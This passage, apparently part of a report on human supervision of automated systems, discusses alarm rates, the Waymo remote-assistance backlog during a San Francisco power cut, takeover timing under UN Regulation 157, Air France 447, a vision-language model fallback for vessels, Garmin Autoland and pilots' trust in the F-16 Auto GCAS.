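Suppressing alerts while the operator is busy is riskier, because busy moments are often dangerous ones. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose it for a submarine crew member who has to monitor both cyber alerts and combat systems. The software would estimate workload from data the submarine already records, such as more than 15 nearby contacts or at least three manoeuvres in an hour, and withhold low-value alerts when workload is high. It would separately estimate the chance of a real attack and let more alerts through when that chance is high. It would also keep every hidden alert for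 audit, and the operator would regularly have to review a sample. The paper reports no tests of the design, and Conklin and colleagues describe the link between their workload signals and human performance as a hypothesis.

The process industries limit the alarm rate instead. Under their alarm standard, ANSI/ISA-18.2, about six alarms an hour is acceptable for one operator, and about twelve is the most a person can manage over time. More than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood. The busier Swedish emergency departments would exceed the hourly limit many times over, though several staff share those alarms.

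The operator of 20 vehicles, by contrast, would get 0.6 alerts an hour under "any". One operator could supervise about 200 such vehicles before reaching six alerts an hour, but 97% of them would still be false. A rate limit therefore prevents overload but doesn't keep operators from distrusting the alerts. A company can also meet the limit by raising thresholds until the monitors miss hazards, so it should report missed hazards alongside the alarm rate. Alerts can also cluster, so an operator could be overloaded for ten minutes even when the hourly average is low.

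### Many vehicles asking at once

A simple queue shows why the average misleads. Suppose that one operator handles requests from a fleet, and each takes a minute on average. If requests arrive independently and handling times vary at random, the average wait is

*S* × *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*),

where *S* is the average handling time and *ρ* is the share of time the operator is busy.

| Requests per hour | Operator busy | Average wait |
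|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 7 seconds |
| 30 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 48 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 60 or more | All the time | Grows for as long as the demand lasts |

The wait rises steeply well before the operator reaches full capacity. The formula fails when one cause affects many vehicles at once. If all 20 vehicles alert the operator at the same moment, the last one waits 19 minutes, even if the operator was idle beforehand.

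Waymo's robotaxis had this problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. The vehicles treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new.

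Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator more detail. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point. Requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 pm, and the company suspended rides at about 5:55 pm. The vehicles made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and required outside help. More than 96% ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, and staff or first responders had to retrieve the others. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

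In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), city departments identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline, and one caller spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The hotline was a second queue, which the power cut had also overloaded.

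The accounts differ in places. Waymo knew of two vehicles that first responders had moved, while the city recorded at least four incidents. Waymo says its vehicles had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours, but firefighters arriving at the burning substation at about 2:20 pm found a Waymo vehicle blocking traffic. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as vehicles. Its figure of 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's percentages.

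Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Stopping to request help was defensible for each car, but the design treated the requests as separate events even though they had one cause. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent might have to get one car out of the way before answering the next car's request could help.

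A rough calculation shows how sensitive such a system is to how often vehicles ask for help. Waymo (2026) said that in February it had about 70 remote agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000. Suppose that all 70 had been available to the 829 vehicles, that each answer took 30 seconds, and that a vehicle reached a dark signal after every minute of driving. The agents could give 140 answers a minute. If the vehicles asked at one signal in ten, they would make about 79 requests a minute, which the agents could handle. At one signal in five, they would make about 151, and a queue would form. Only the staffing and vehicle numbers are real. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's inquiry disclosed how often agents intervene, so the true request rates remain unknown.

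Waymo's main remedy in effect groups requests by cause. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that every vehicle there has the context to cross dark signals with fewer requests. It has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests. But marking a region removes a human check from some crossings, so the company must be confident that the vehicles handle them well without it. Suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, presumably because cars already on the road still had to pass dark signals to park or return to a depot.

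Aviation is starting with smaller fleets. AVweb reports that NASA and Wisk Aero, which is developing a pilotless aircraft, have completed a simulation in which one ground supervisor oversaw three autonomous aircraft. The aircraft flew fixed instrument routes between two airfields in the San Francisco Bay Area, among conventional traffic. The supervisor spoke to air traffic controllers during normal operation and planned contingencies. Researchers measured response times, task delays, situational awareness and workload, but AVweb does not give the results.

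Good results with three aircraft might not carry over to larger fleets. If each aircraft independently needs the supervisor 10% of the time, at least two of three aircraft need help at once about 3% of the time. With 20 aircraft, at least two need help at once 61% of the time. Three aircraft can also overload one person if they all lose their radio link at once, or if their destination closes and they all need a new route. The planned contingencies should therefore include at least one event that affects every aircraft.

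## Handing control to a person and back

Even when an operator answers an alert in time, the handover takes longer than that first response suggests, because people can take hold of the controls well before they know what to do with them. An operator may also be ready to take over but unable to tell whether the automation has disengaged.

### Six steps from alert to steady control

Suppose the operator of the taxiing aircraft is reading a checklist when the monitor for unfamiliar images reports that the light has become too poor for the network. The operator then has to complete six steps.

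| Step | What the operator does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears the alert | Another sound masks it |
| Look | Looks up at the runway | Keeps looking at the display |
| Understand | Sees that the aircraft is drifting left | Sees its position but not its drift |
| Decide | Chooses between steering back and stopping | Chooses an action that suits a different fault |
| Take the controls | Takes hold of the steering and brakes | Both the operator and the automation steer, or neither does |
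| Stabilise | Steers until the aircraft holds the line | Overcorrects |

People don't always follow this order. A startled operator may grab the controls before working out the problem. A researcher who stops timing when the operator first touches the controls would then record the handover as finished, even though the operator had not yet looked outside.

In a study for the German insurers' accident research body, Tobias Vogelpohl, Mark Vollrath and colleagues measured several of these steps separately. They asked heavily distracted drivers in a simulator to take over from an automated car and recorded how long it took for 90% of them to reach each step.

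| Point in the handover | Time for 90% of drivers |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 seconds |
| First look at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 seconds |

Some drivers were therefore in sole control for several seconds before they checked their speed or the traffic behind them. This delay may be harmless when the driver only has to stay in lane, but it may be dangerous when they have to change lanes.

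Drivers take even longer to steer steadily. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. Drivers needed a similar time whether the automation switched off at regular intervals or because they had been looking away from the road, although they steered more steadily when they could predict the handover.

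### What takeover studies measure

In a 2019 meta-analysis, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation. The mean takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the means for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing something that required looking away from the road. They responded sooner if the situation was urgent, if the request included sound or vibration, or if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment.

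Short takeover times are hard to interpret because urgency can shorten them without improving the takeover. Christian Gold and colleagues warned drivers either 5 or 7 seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Drivers with 5 seconds decided sooner but generally handled the situation worse, so a designer who compared only takeover times would prefer the shorter warning.

People take their time resuming control when there is no emergency. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over at 70 mph when they felt ready. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with no other task and 6.1 seconds for drivers who had been reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to almost 26 seconds. If the median is 6 seconds and response times vary as much as in the first group of the time-budget example, about 15% of drivers will need more than 10 seconds to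 take over.

Ship operators usually have more time to take over, but they also need more. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on highly automated inland vessels which suggests that takeovers can last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. It also cites a 2025 survey about conventional merchant ships, where estimates of takeover time were on the order of minutes, partly because the officer may have to walk to the controls. In a third study it cites, operators performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, and the outcome depended on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond.

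Most of the driving evidence comes from simulators. Participants can't be hurt, they are rarely asleep, they usually know that a takeover is coming, and the automation has typically been driving for minutes rather than months. The practice effect in the meta-analysis is a particular problem because a participant may face several takeover requests in an afternoon, while a driver who gets one a year is nearly a beginner every time. These limits probably make simulator times too short for many real drivers, though some participants may respond slowly because they know that nothing is at stake. Takeover studies are therefore better for comparing two designs than for setting a deadline that almost every driver can meet.

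### The fallback sequence in UN Regulation 157

Regulators have had to set deadlines anyway. United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep in lane at up to 130 km/h without continuous input from the driver. A driver may use such a system only on roads that separate opposing traffic and ban pedestrians and cyclists. When it needs the driver back, the following sequence begins:

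1. The system issues a *transition demand*, a request to take over. It combines a visual signal with sound, vibration or both. The system keeps driving, and shuts off any entertainment on the car's own screens.
2. Within 4 seconds, the system escalates the demand and adds a vibrating or other physical warning if it hasn't already given one.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the system starts a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began. It turns on the hazard lights and brings the car to a stop, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s².
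4. Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off. The car can't move off without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the next engine start.

The 10 seconds are a minimum, but the system may start the manoeuvre at once after a severe failure. It also doesn't wait for the driver if a collision is imminent, and must then brake as hard as necessary or steer around the obstacle. The regulation defines a collision as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² can't avoid it.

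For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 m in 10 seconds and another 163 m while braking to a stop at 4 m/s². The system must therefore issue the demand to the driver more than half a kilometre before the exit.

The car also has to check that the driver is available before they have to take over. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver at once and issues a transition demand within 15 seconds. If a driver falls asleep just after passing the check, the 30 seconds, the 15 seconds and the 10 seconds before the manoeuvre can add up to 55 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels about 2 km. This is safe only if the system can drive on its own for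 that whole time.

A driver absorbed in a film still blinks and moves their head, so these signs show only that the driver is awake. The regulation therefore sets a stricter test for completing the handover. When the driver responds to a demand by taking hold of the wheel, the system switches off only if it also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This test does not confirm that the driver has understood the situation.

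The 4- and 10-second timings appear to be current, although other parts of the regulation are changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running record of the amendments, summarises four later supplements, the last adopted in June 2025. These cover topics such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and where the car may change lanes, and none of the summaries mentions a change to either timing. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, with further amendments notified in January 2026. More supplements are due for a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

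A broader regulation now exists alongside Regulation 157. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. The new regulation is number 185, and its drafters amended the fallback requirements shortly before adoption (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Under a proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), Regulation 157 would no longer apply to lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules, so the old timings may not carry over.

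In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA welcomes the new rules but warns against underestimating the demands on people who supervise these systems. It also calls for the role of the "fallback user" to be transparent and consistent across regulations.

### Air France 447

Regulation 157 requires the car to keep driving while the driver gets ready to take over. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had no such time to prepare. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The flight computers detected that the airspeed readings no longer agreed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

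The monitoring had correctly detected bad data, but the only recovery controllers were the two co-pilots, since the captain was resting. Within a couple of seconds, one of them said he had the controls. Many driving studies judge a takeover by its speed, and by that measure this one was excellent.

He then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 while losing speed. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The whole sequence lasted less than four and a half minutes. The 2012 final report by the French accident investigation bureau, BEA, found that ice had made each airspeed display wrong for little more than a minute at most. The crew did not recognise the stall even after this original fault had cleared.

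The cockpit made the third step, understanding, especially difficult. No display clearly showed the crew that the airspeeds disagreed, although the computers had detected this. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low, because the system then treated the data behind the warning as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning could start again. The flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times and may have encouraged him to keep the nose up. The BEA recommended reviewing the logic of both the stall warning and the flight director.

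The fault that disabled the autopilot also took away information the pilots needed, so they had to take control when the situation was hardest to understand. In a similar system, a designer could have the automation announce the cause ("airspeeds disagree") and briefly hold a safe pitch and thrust, giving the crew time to work out what has happened before they have to act.

But the accident doesn't prove that the autopilot should have stayed on. An autopilot following a false airspeed might have caused a stall or an overspeed. Holding a fixed pitch and thrust would also be wrong in some situations, such as after an engine failure. Crews usually coped with this handover. The BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which similar aircraft lost reliable airspeed. The autopilot disconnected in all of them, and apart from some deliberate descents, the crews kept their altitude within about 1,000 feet.

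Gaps in training partly explain why events differed from what the designers expected. Neither co-pilot had practised manual flying with unreliable airspeed at high altitude. The BEA also questioned the assumption that a crew will first control the flight path and then diagnose the fault. A surprise can take away both abilities at once, just as three monitors can fail together. The bureau described this as a common failure mode.

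### When a pilot counts as the second layer

In the machine-learning autopilot that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the pilot takes over only if the automatic recovery controller has not solved the problem. The pilot therefore faces situations that both the autopilot and the recovery controller have failed to handle. These will be rare, so the pilot has little practice with them, and they are likely to be harder than average.

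Under the paper's general rules, a recovery controller must cover every operating point and meet the level of assurance required for the primary controller's job. The ASTM standard's drafters also discussed whether the safety monitor should consider a recovery controller's availability before selecting it, but they left this out of the requirements because they thought it too prescriptive. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that later work could address special considerations for piloted aircraft.

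Applied to a person, these rules lead to several conditions. At every operating point where the design relies on the pilot:

- The pilot is awake, within reach of the controls and free to respond.
- The alert and the pilot's commands travel by a route that the fault has not cut.
- The pilot has information that does not come from the failed sensor.
- The time budget covers all six steps, including stabilising the aircraft.
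- The pilot has practised this recovery recently, starting from a surprise.

A safety pilot on a test flight can meet most of these conditions, because the flight is short, the pilot has been briefed on what might fail, and the pilot's only job is to watch the aircraft. The same person might meet none of them in the ninth hour of a routine flight. Success with a safety pilot in a test programme is therefore weak evidence that pilots in service can do the same job.

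| Condition of the pilot | What fails | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| Asleep or unconscious | The pilot doesn't respond, however early the warning | A recovery that starts without consent |
| Overloaded | The pilot responds late or deals with another problem first | A safe state that the automation can hold for longer, and fewer competing tasks |
| Out of radio contact | The alert doesn't reach a remote pilot, or the pilot's commands don't reach the aircraft | An onboard recovery, such as a planned route to a landing site |
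| Misled by the same fault | The pilot responds promptly but wrongly | An independent instrument and a clear statement of what has failed |

The system can monitor the first three, for example with an eye-tracking camera, a count of open tasks or a regular radio signal. If the pilot is unavailable, the system can treat this like any other gap in recovery coverage and slow down, land or avoid conditions that require a person. The fourth is harder to detect because the pilot appears to be responding normally.

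A fault that affects both the automatic recovery and the pilot can make them fail together much more often, as these invented figures illustrate. Suppose the automatic recovery fails once in 1,000 emergencies, and a pilot who takes over fails once in 10. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 emergencies. Now suppose that half of the automatic failures come from a sensor fault that also misleads the pilot, who then fails 9 times in 10. Both now fail once in 2,000 emergencies, five times as often. Testing pilots only with working instruments would not reveal this increase.

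### A safe manoeuvre while the operator gets ready

A system that can't hand control to a person immediately may still be able to act cautiously while it waits. Christensen and colleagues built such a system for small autonomous vessels supervised from shore. They wanted it to fit a draft international code for autonomous ships. The code requires a vessel outside its permitted conditions to enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator. The operator must be able to override the automation at all times, and the automation may not change the voyage plan without approval.

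Their system uses a vision-language model, a neural network that can interpret an image and answer in words. Ordinary collision avoidance might treat a blue-and-white flag on a buoy as a small obstacle. A vision-language model may recognise that it warns of divers in the water. The system works as follows:

1. An alert reports that something unusual is happening.
2. Conventional software draws up to 15 short, numbered paths over the camera image, leaving out those that don't stay on the water.
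3. The model chooses one path, or chooses to stay in place, and gives a brief reason.
4. The vessel follows the path slowly until the operator takes over with a joystick.

The second step limits the harm the model can do because the model can't generate a path across a dock, though it can still choose a path through the divers.

The researchers first tested the choices on 40 harbour images, some edited with AI to add a fire or a sign. At least 11 people judged each image, and a choice counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them accepted it. The best model made an acceptable choice in 68% of the images (95% confidence interval 52% to 80%). Always staying in place was acceptable in 45%, and always taking the rightmost path in 50%. The best model took about 16 seconds to answer, while a faster setting took under 7 seconds and made an acceptable choice in 60%.

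In simulations based on the ten images with a fire, the chosen path took the vessel on average 3.5 m further from the fire after 60 seconds. But after 10 seconds, the vessel was 0.3 m closer than at the start. The model therefore helps least in the first few seconds, before an operator can take over. Diver flags were also difficult, and 64% of the models' answers about them were in the lowest quarter of scores for understanding the scene.

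The team then tried the whole sequence on the water in five sessions, all with a diver flag. A person raised the alert by hand, the model chose a path, and an operator on shore took over and brought the vessel to a dock. The sequence worked, but the model, chosen for its understanding of diver flags, took about 30 seconds to respond. In that time, a vessel travels about 15 m at 1 knot and more than 150 m at 10 knots. An operator who needs only 20 seconds to take over has control before the model proposes a path. Christensen and colleagues recommend a model that responds within 10 seconds and keeps re-evaluating the scene.

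The same five sessions were also a study of the handover. Operators thought aloud and answered questions afterwards. They needed a constant, explicit display of who was in control. They had to divide their attention between the map and the camera view, and asked for the hazard and the recommended path to appear in the camera view. Under time pressure they preferred short phrases to dense text, and they wanted to know when the system had last detected the hazard.

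These are useful leads for a designer, but Christensen and colleagues call the findings "formative only". Five sessions can show very little about how often something goes wrong. A display that confuses one operator in five would have a 33% chance of confusing none of the five. Even if all five handovers succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. The sessions also used only one scenario, so they don't show how an operator would handle an unfamiliar hazard or several vessels at once. And because a person raised each alert, the sessions didn't test misses or false alarms.

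### Making the transfer clear and smooth

Pilots who share an aircraft are taught to exchange control in three steps. One pilot offers control, the other accepts it aloud, and the first confirms. An automated system can do the same by requesting a takeover, detecting a deliberate response, and announcing that the person has control. Without that announcement, the person may assume that the automation is still steering. On Air France 447, one co-pilot announced that he was taking the controls, but the other took them back almost immediately without saying so.

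A partial handover can cause similar confusion. When a driver switches off a lane-keeping system, Regulation 157 forbids the car from automatically switching to another mode that continuously steers or controls speed. Otherwise, the driver might feel the car steering and believe the full system was still on. Emergency braking stays active, and the car may help with steering temporarily if it gradually reduces that help.

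The positions of the controls matter too. An automatic controller may be holding the steering far to one side to counter a crosswind or a fault. If it disengages while the person's control is centred, the machine lurches. In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot held the wings roughly level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left, which hid how close the aircraft was to going out of control. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. Two people were seriously injured.

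The vehicle can lurch at handover if the position of the person's control doesn't match the automation's current command. Motors can prevent this by moving the control to match, which also lets the person feel how hard the automation is working. If the control has no motors, as with many joysticks, the system can treat the person's first input as a change from the current command. A joystick at rest would then leave the rudder where it was. But the operator may expect a centred joystick to mean a centred rudder, so the display has to show the difference. The system can also wait until the control matches the command before it transfers control, though this delay would be dangerous in an emergency.

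The draft ship code lets a person take control back at any time. Regulation 157 generally does too, but it allows the car to delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre, and to weaken or suppress an input that would cause a collision. This exception makes sense when a driver, startled by hard braking, swerves towards the next lane. But if the car is braking for an obstacle that isn't there, the driver may be unable to stop the braking immediately. The lane-keeping system never takes control back by itself. The car must pass its checks again, and the driver must then activate the system deliberately.

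A person who could take control may prefer not to, as in an emergency landing in Colorado. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen. According to the operator, the pilots put on oxygen masks, and Garmin's Autoland system engaged automatically once the cabin pressure had fallen too far. The system chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew there and landed. Garmin described it as the first use of Autoland from start to finish in a real emergency.

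The automated radio messages reported that the pilot was incapacitated, and early news stories repeated this. The operator said that both pilots were conscious and had decided to leave the system in control because the situation was complex. A more accurate message would have been that Autoland was flying and the pilots' condition was unknown. Air traffic controllers would still have cleared the runway, but would also have known that a pilot might take over.

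Engaging without consent was sensible, because a pilot who is short of oxygen may feel well and refuse help. The same problem affects the return of control, because a pilot can cancel Autoland by disconnecting the autopilot, and a confused pilot can do this as easily as a clear-headed one. The system could first require evidence of alertness, such as a correct answer to a simple question, but that could delay a capable pilot who sees another aircraft on the runway.

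## Earning trust in automatic intervention

The King Air's pilots left Autoland in control although they could have taken over. Fighter pilots face a similar choice long before any emergency, because they can switch off the system meant to keep them from hitting the ground. They may do so if they distrust it, but too much trust may lead them to take risks it can't protect them from. The US Air Force has followed pilots' trust in one such system, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), from flight tests into everyday service.

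### How the F-16 system works

Auto GCAS prevents controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. A hard turn can drain blood from a pilot's brain until they lose consciousness. Pilots also become disoriented, or concentrate on a target for too long. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the system works:

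1. The navigation system locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map.
2. The software predicts the aircraft's path, using a model of the recovery manoeuvre.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby terrain that the aircraft could hit.
4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If a collision is imminent, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 *g*, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

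To decide when the recovery should start, the developers measured when pilots would start it themselves. Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Pilots accepted a recovery if it was aggressive and started no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground. They considered earlier recoveries a nuisance.

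Suppose an F-16 is diving towards flat ground at 200 m/s and an angle of 30 degrees, so it descends at 100 m/s. A simple estimate, which ignores the time needed to roll level and build up the pull, is that it loses about 140 m of height during a 5 *g* pull-up. The recovery must therefore start above 140 m, but pilots will consider it a nuisance if it starts above 290 m. The 150 m between these heights must allow for all the errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted manoeuvre.

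A warning would have to come earlier, because even a pilot who is aware of the situation needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery reliably, according to Niedober and colleagues. In this dive, it would have to sound at 340 m or higher, which pilots would consider too early. The developers concluded that a nuisance-free warning was impossible and automated the recovery. A 2005–06 review had also found that the rate of these crashes was unchanged even though the military had added many ground warning systems. The case for automatic recovery is weaker for airliners, which rarely fly close to terrain on purpose, and terrain warnings have helped to reduce such accidents in aviation generally.

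To warn the pilot, two chevrons move towards each other from the sides of the head-up display and meet when the recovery begins. A pilot who sees them closing can pull up first. The pilot can also override a recovery or turn the system off. As with Autoland, a confused pilot could therefore stop a correct recovery.

The system has three requirements, in order of priority, which Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, sets out:

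1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must let the pilot fly low, attack ground targets, fight other aircraft and fly in close formation.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must manoeuvre the aircraft automatically to avoid the ground.

Preventing collisions is the collision avoidance system's last priority. If it came first, designers could justify starting every recovery earlier, which might prevent a few more crashes but would give pilots more reason to turn the system off.

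### Twelve saves

*Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*, an undated page from the system's co-developer, Lockheed Martin, gives the highest count for the F-16, with 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved since late 2014. FAASTeam's *1 Sec to Live* (2025), a US aviation safety notice, also gives 12 F-16s. Two older pages from the Air Force Research Laboratory give lower figures. One reports 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020, and the other, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s, one of them flown by a pilot who became disoriented over Alaska in 2020.

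None of these sources defines a save, but the best-known case shows how the Air Force identified one. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 *g*, and his F-16 fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet. His instructor radioed him to recover and then saw the aircraft pull up, but told Shapiro that he didn't know at first whether the student or the system had pulled it up. Only the head-up display recording showed that the student had been unconscious when the system engaged. According to Lockheed Martin, the student pulled harder himself as he regained consciousness.

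Counting an event as a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is easy when the pilot was unconscious and seconds from the ground, but harder when the pilot was conscious and might have pulled up a moment later. The number of pilots saved can also be higher than the number of deaths prevented. The Air Force had predicted that the system would save about 14 F-16s but only 10 lives over the fleet's remaining service, presumably because some pilots would have ejected. The later count of 13 pilots saved in 12 aircraft seems to include everyone on board.

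The 12 saves also can't be converted to a rate, because the sources don't say how many hours the equipped aircraft flew or how many of them hit the ground anyway. Colonel Pete Mapes, the physician whose research persuaded the Air Force to adopt the system, had rejected an earlier study of these crashes for a similar reason, that it did not relate them to flying hours. An Air Force specialist told AFRL that the system had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16 models that carried it. To check this, an analyst would need the crash rates of those aircraft before and after they received the system.

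The flight tests are stronger evidence that the recovery itself works. By autumn 2010 the system had performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, which puts the failure rate in those test conditions below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. The developers' estimate that the system could prevent 98% of such accidents comes instead from past crashes of pilots who did not have the system.

### Trust among test pilots and engineers

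Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, studied 15 test pilots whose median experience with the system was 2.5 years. They used questionnaires, interviews and observation of test missions. When asked how much they would accept on the ten-level scale of automation, most pilots chose level 7, where the computer does the whole job and then tells the person. This level seems surprisingly high for people trained to rely on themselves. It matches "act and inform", one of the five outputs a monitor can have.

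Niedober and colleagues asked 15 of the system's engineers the same question, and 80% chose level 7. When the engineers guessed what pilots would choose, level 7 was again the most common answer, at 46%. The engineers therefore understood the pilots fairly well, though both groups had worked on the system for years and had worked with each other.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) attributes the test pilots' trust mainly to the lack of false alarms. The pilots also valued the system's record in tests, the chevrons, and a recovery manoeuvre like the one they had learned in training. Some also said that their respect for the system's engineers had made them trust it more even before they flew with it, and that they would rather hear about a new technology from another pilot than from a manager.

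Rumours reduced trust in the system. People blamed it for failing to prevent the crash of an aircraft that wasn't carrying it, and some pilots believed they had flown with it when they had used a different system. A designer can't fix this kind of distrust by improving the monitor.

Eleven of the pilots also marked a graph of trust against capability, on which a diagonal line represented a perfect match. Most started below the line, on the distrustful side, and moved closer to it with experience but stayed slightly below. Because the pilots judged the capability themselves, these marks don't show whether their trust matched how well the system really performs. A pilot who overestimated the system and trusted it accordingly would also be on the line.

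### Three years with operational pilots

Test pilots know a system unusually well, so the Air Force also surveyed and interviewed ordinary F-16 pilots from 2015 to 2018. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises this work.

| Year of study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Had experienced an activation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 142 | 168 | About 10% | Highly variable, "moderate at best" |
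| Second | 100 | 131 | About 20% | Moderate to high |
| Third | 77 | 103 | About 34% | Very high among all pilots |

In the first-year survey, trust was related to how well pilots thought the system performed, what benefits they saw in it, and whether they expected automation in general to be perfect. Many pilots knew little about the system, and early errors caused uncertainty. The first-year interviews seem more favourable. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. These findings may be compatible, because a pilot can approve of a system and still want more experience with it before relying on it.

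Ho and colleagues were surprised that activations did not damage the system's reputation. Pilots often attributed faults to hardware problems instead of blaming the system as a whole. Technical explanations helped them do this, so an engineer may preserve more trust by telling pilots what caused an unwanted recovery than by fixing the problem silently.

Lyons describes the video of the unconscious student's recovery as the tipping point in the second year. A later save with a student and an instructor on board had a similar effect. Pilots also became familiar with the manoeuvre by practising with PARS, a related function that lets them start a recovery by hand. By the third year the system was part of their formal training.

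A new cause of nuisance activations also appeared in the second year, and by the third the engineers had prepared a fix but not yet delivered it. Trust was still very high, because pilots understood the problem, could predict when it would happen and could do something about it. The test pilots' emphasis on avoiding false alarms therefore needs qualifying, since pilots may tolerate some unwanted recoveries if they know what causes them.

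So much changed over the three years that the study can't show which change raised trust most. The summary doesn't state whether the same pilots took part each year, and the number surveyed fell by almost half. If pilots who disliked the system were less likely to answer later surveys, average trust would rise even if nobody changed their mind. Some people who developed or promoted the system also helped with the research, which gave the researchers access but may have made pilots less willing to criticise the system.

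Self-reports also can't show what pilots do in the air. A pilot may report high trust but still turn the system off, or deny relying on it yet gradually fly lower. Flight recordings could show both behaviors. Koltai and colleagues propose a simulator experiment that would compare how low pilots fly with and without the chevrons.

### Switching off a useful system

In the first year of the field study, some units flew with Auto GCAS off, and others turned it off for formation flights. Lyons does not report how often it was off, and the lost protection also depends on how risky the flying was during that time. Suppose the system prevents 98% of ground collisions when it is on, and pilots turn it off for 10% of their flying. If the risk is the same throughout, it prevents about 88% of collisions overall. If that 10% of flying carries 30% of the risk, it prevents only about 69%. Pilots are most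 likely to find the system intrusive when they manoeuvre hard near the ground, which is also when they are most likely to need it.

People may reject a safety system because they think they don't need it, as well as because they distrust it. Several test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that Auto GCAS would help other pilots but that they were too competent to need it themselves. Some decision makers believed that good pilots don't crash, so the programme's supporters promoted the system as a way to improve combat ability as well as safety.

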